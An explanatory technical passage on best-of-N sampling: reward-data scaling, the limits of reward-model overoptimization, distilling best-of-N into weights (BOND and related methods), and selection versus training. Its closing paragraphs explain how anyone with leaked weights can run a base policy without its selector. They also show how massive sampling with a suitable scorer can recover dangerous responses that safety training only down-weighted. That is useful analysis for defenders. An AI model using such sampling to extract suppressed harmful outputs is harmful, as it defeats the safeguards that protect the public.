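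*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the amount of preference data affects best-of-N. The study used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained model, it measured the highest true reward that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 draws. This peak grew roughly as the square root of log n, where n is the number of comparisons. The fit had an R² between 0.947 and 0.992 across model sizes, with clean or noisy labels, and was nearly the same for best-of-N and exponential tilting. For the smallest reward model, log n without the square root fitted about equally well.

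Aouad and colleagues obtained the tilting results by reweighting the same 8,192 responses, which is soft best-of-N with a large sample. They did not train a policy, so the experiment compares two ways of selecting responses and is not evidence about trained models. A direct test against reinforcement learning is still to come.

Their theory assumes that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. It limits the gain over the base policy to

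σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pn))),

where K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimising beyond K ≈ log(pn) gains nothing. Since best-of-N has a KL divergence of about ln N − 1, the useful number of draws grows in proportion to n. The worst-case theory for expected reward is much more cautious. There, ε_RM falls as 1/√n and the best N grows only as n^(1/3).

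In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the reward model scores each response by its expected true reward given the data. Every policy's expected score therefore equals its expected true reward, so the theory predicts a plateau. This assumption accounts for part of the difference from the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, since real reward models are not guaranteed to score responses this way.

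### Distilling best-of-N into the weights

Distillation trains a model π to imitate the best-of-N policy π_N, so that generating a response takes one sample instead of N. The simplest way is to fine-tune the base policy on responses that best-of-N selected. This minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(π_N ‖ π), which heavily penalises the model for missing responses that best-of-N would return, so the model may spread its probability too widely. The backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π_N), penalises responses that best-of-N would rarely return, and minimising it can make the model concentrate on too few responses.

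BOND, Sessa and colleagues' method, minimises a weighted sum of the forward and backward KL divergences. In a summarisation experiment with N = 8, equal weights reduced both divergences, while training on either one alone left the other higher. The backward part works like reinforcement learning, with the response's quantile F(y) among base-policy scores as the reward. Sessa and colleagues estimate F(y) by drawing a few responses to the same prompt, 16 in this experiment, and counting how many score no higher than y.

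Such estimates become unreliable for large N, because the density ratio of best-of-N contains F^(N−1). A response at the 99th percentile scores above all 16 comparison draws 85% of the time, which makes its estimated quantile 1. This overstates its weight by only 7% for N = 8, but by a factor of 2.7 for N = 100. BOND therefore imitates best-of-2 repeatedly, each time starting from the latest version of the model. Seven perfect rounds would give best-of-128. In experiments with Gemma models, BOND achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning.

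Two other methods from 2024 have the same aim. BoNBoN, by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, trains on both the best and worst sampled responses, so it also uses information from discarded samples. Variational best-of-N, by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, minimises the backward divergence.

A distilled model only approximates the output distribution of best-of-N, so it loses the guarantee that no response becomes more than N times as probable as under the base model. It may imitate best-of-N well on training prompts and poorly on unfamiliar ones, whereas the selection rule works the same way on any prompt. Distillation also fixes N during training. A developer who finds that 100 samples overoptimise the reward model can immediately switch to 20 with best-of-N, but has to retrain a distilled model. The distilled model also learns the flaws of best-of-N, so if a flawed proof gets the top score, the model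 becomes likely to produce it.

Training can also prepare a model for best-of-N sampling instead of replacing the sampling. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes earlier methods that credit only the highest-scoring response in each batch. The credit is that response's score minus either the batch average or the second-best score. If three responses score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the last receives credit of 0.37 or 0.4 and the others receive none. This rewards a model for occasionally producing an excellent response, which best-of-N relies on, even if its typical response gets no better.

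### Who controls the model

Selection over finished responses needs only samples, while training needs the weights, or a fine-tuning service run by whoever holds them.

Selection also makes it easier to change the target. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that learning-based methods have to retrain the language model when preferences change, while best-of-N only needs a new reward model. Different users can have different reward models or values of β with the same base policy, and for a shared prompt they can even select from the same samples.

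This flexibility makes the user wait longer. Drawing the N responses in parallel shortens the wait, but the selector cannot choose until the longest response has finished, so the user sees nothing until then. A trained model can show its first words immediately. QAlign is slower than parallel sampling because its steps are sequential.

The two approaches also combine well. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R and that training has produced the KL-tilted policy for β₁. If a rejection sampler then uses this policy to reach a stronger tilt β₂, the density ratio is at most exp(R/β₂ − R/β₁). With R = 1 and a target of β₂ = 0.1, the ratio can be as high as 22,000 when sampling from the original base policy, but is at most 148 after training at β₁ = 0.2.

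The largest difference for safety appears when someone else runs the model. A selector is a separate program, so anyone with published or leaked weights can run the base policy without it. If that policy gives dangerous instructions in 1% of its responses to some prompt, anyone who runs it directly gets them at that rate, however rarely the selector chose those responses. Training changes the weights, so its effect survives copying, although further training can undo it.

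A person who can draw many samples can recover responses that KL-regularised training suppressed, without retraining the model. The KL-tilted policy lowers a response's probability by at most a factor of exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a response that made up 1% of the base policy's output still appears, on average, at least once per 2.2 million draws, and a user with a scorer that recognises it can find it with best-of-N.
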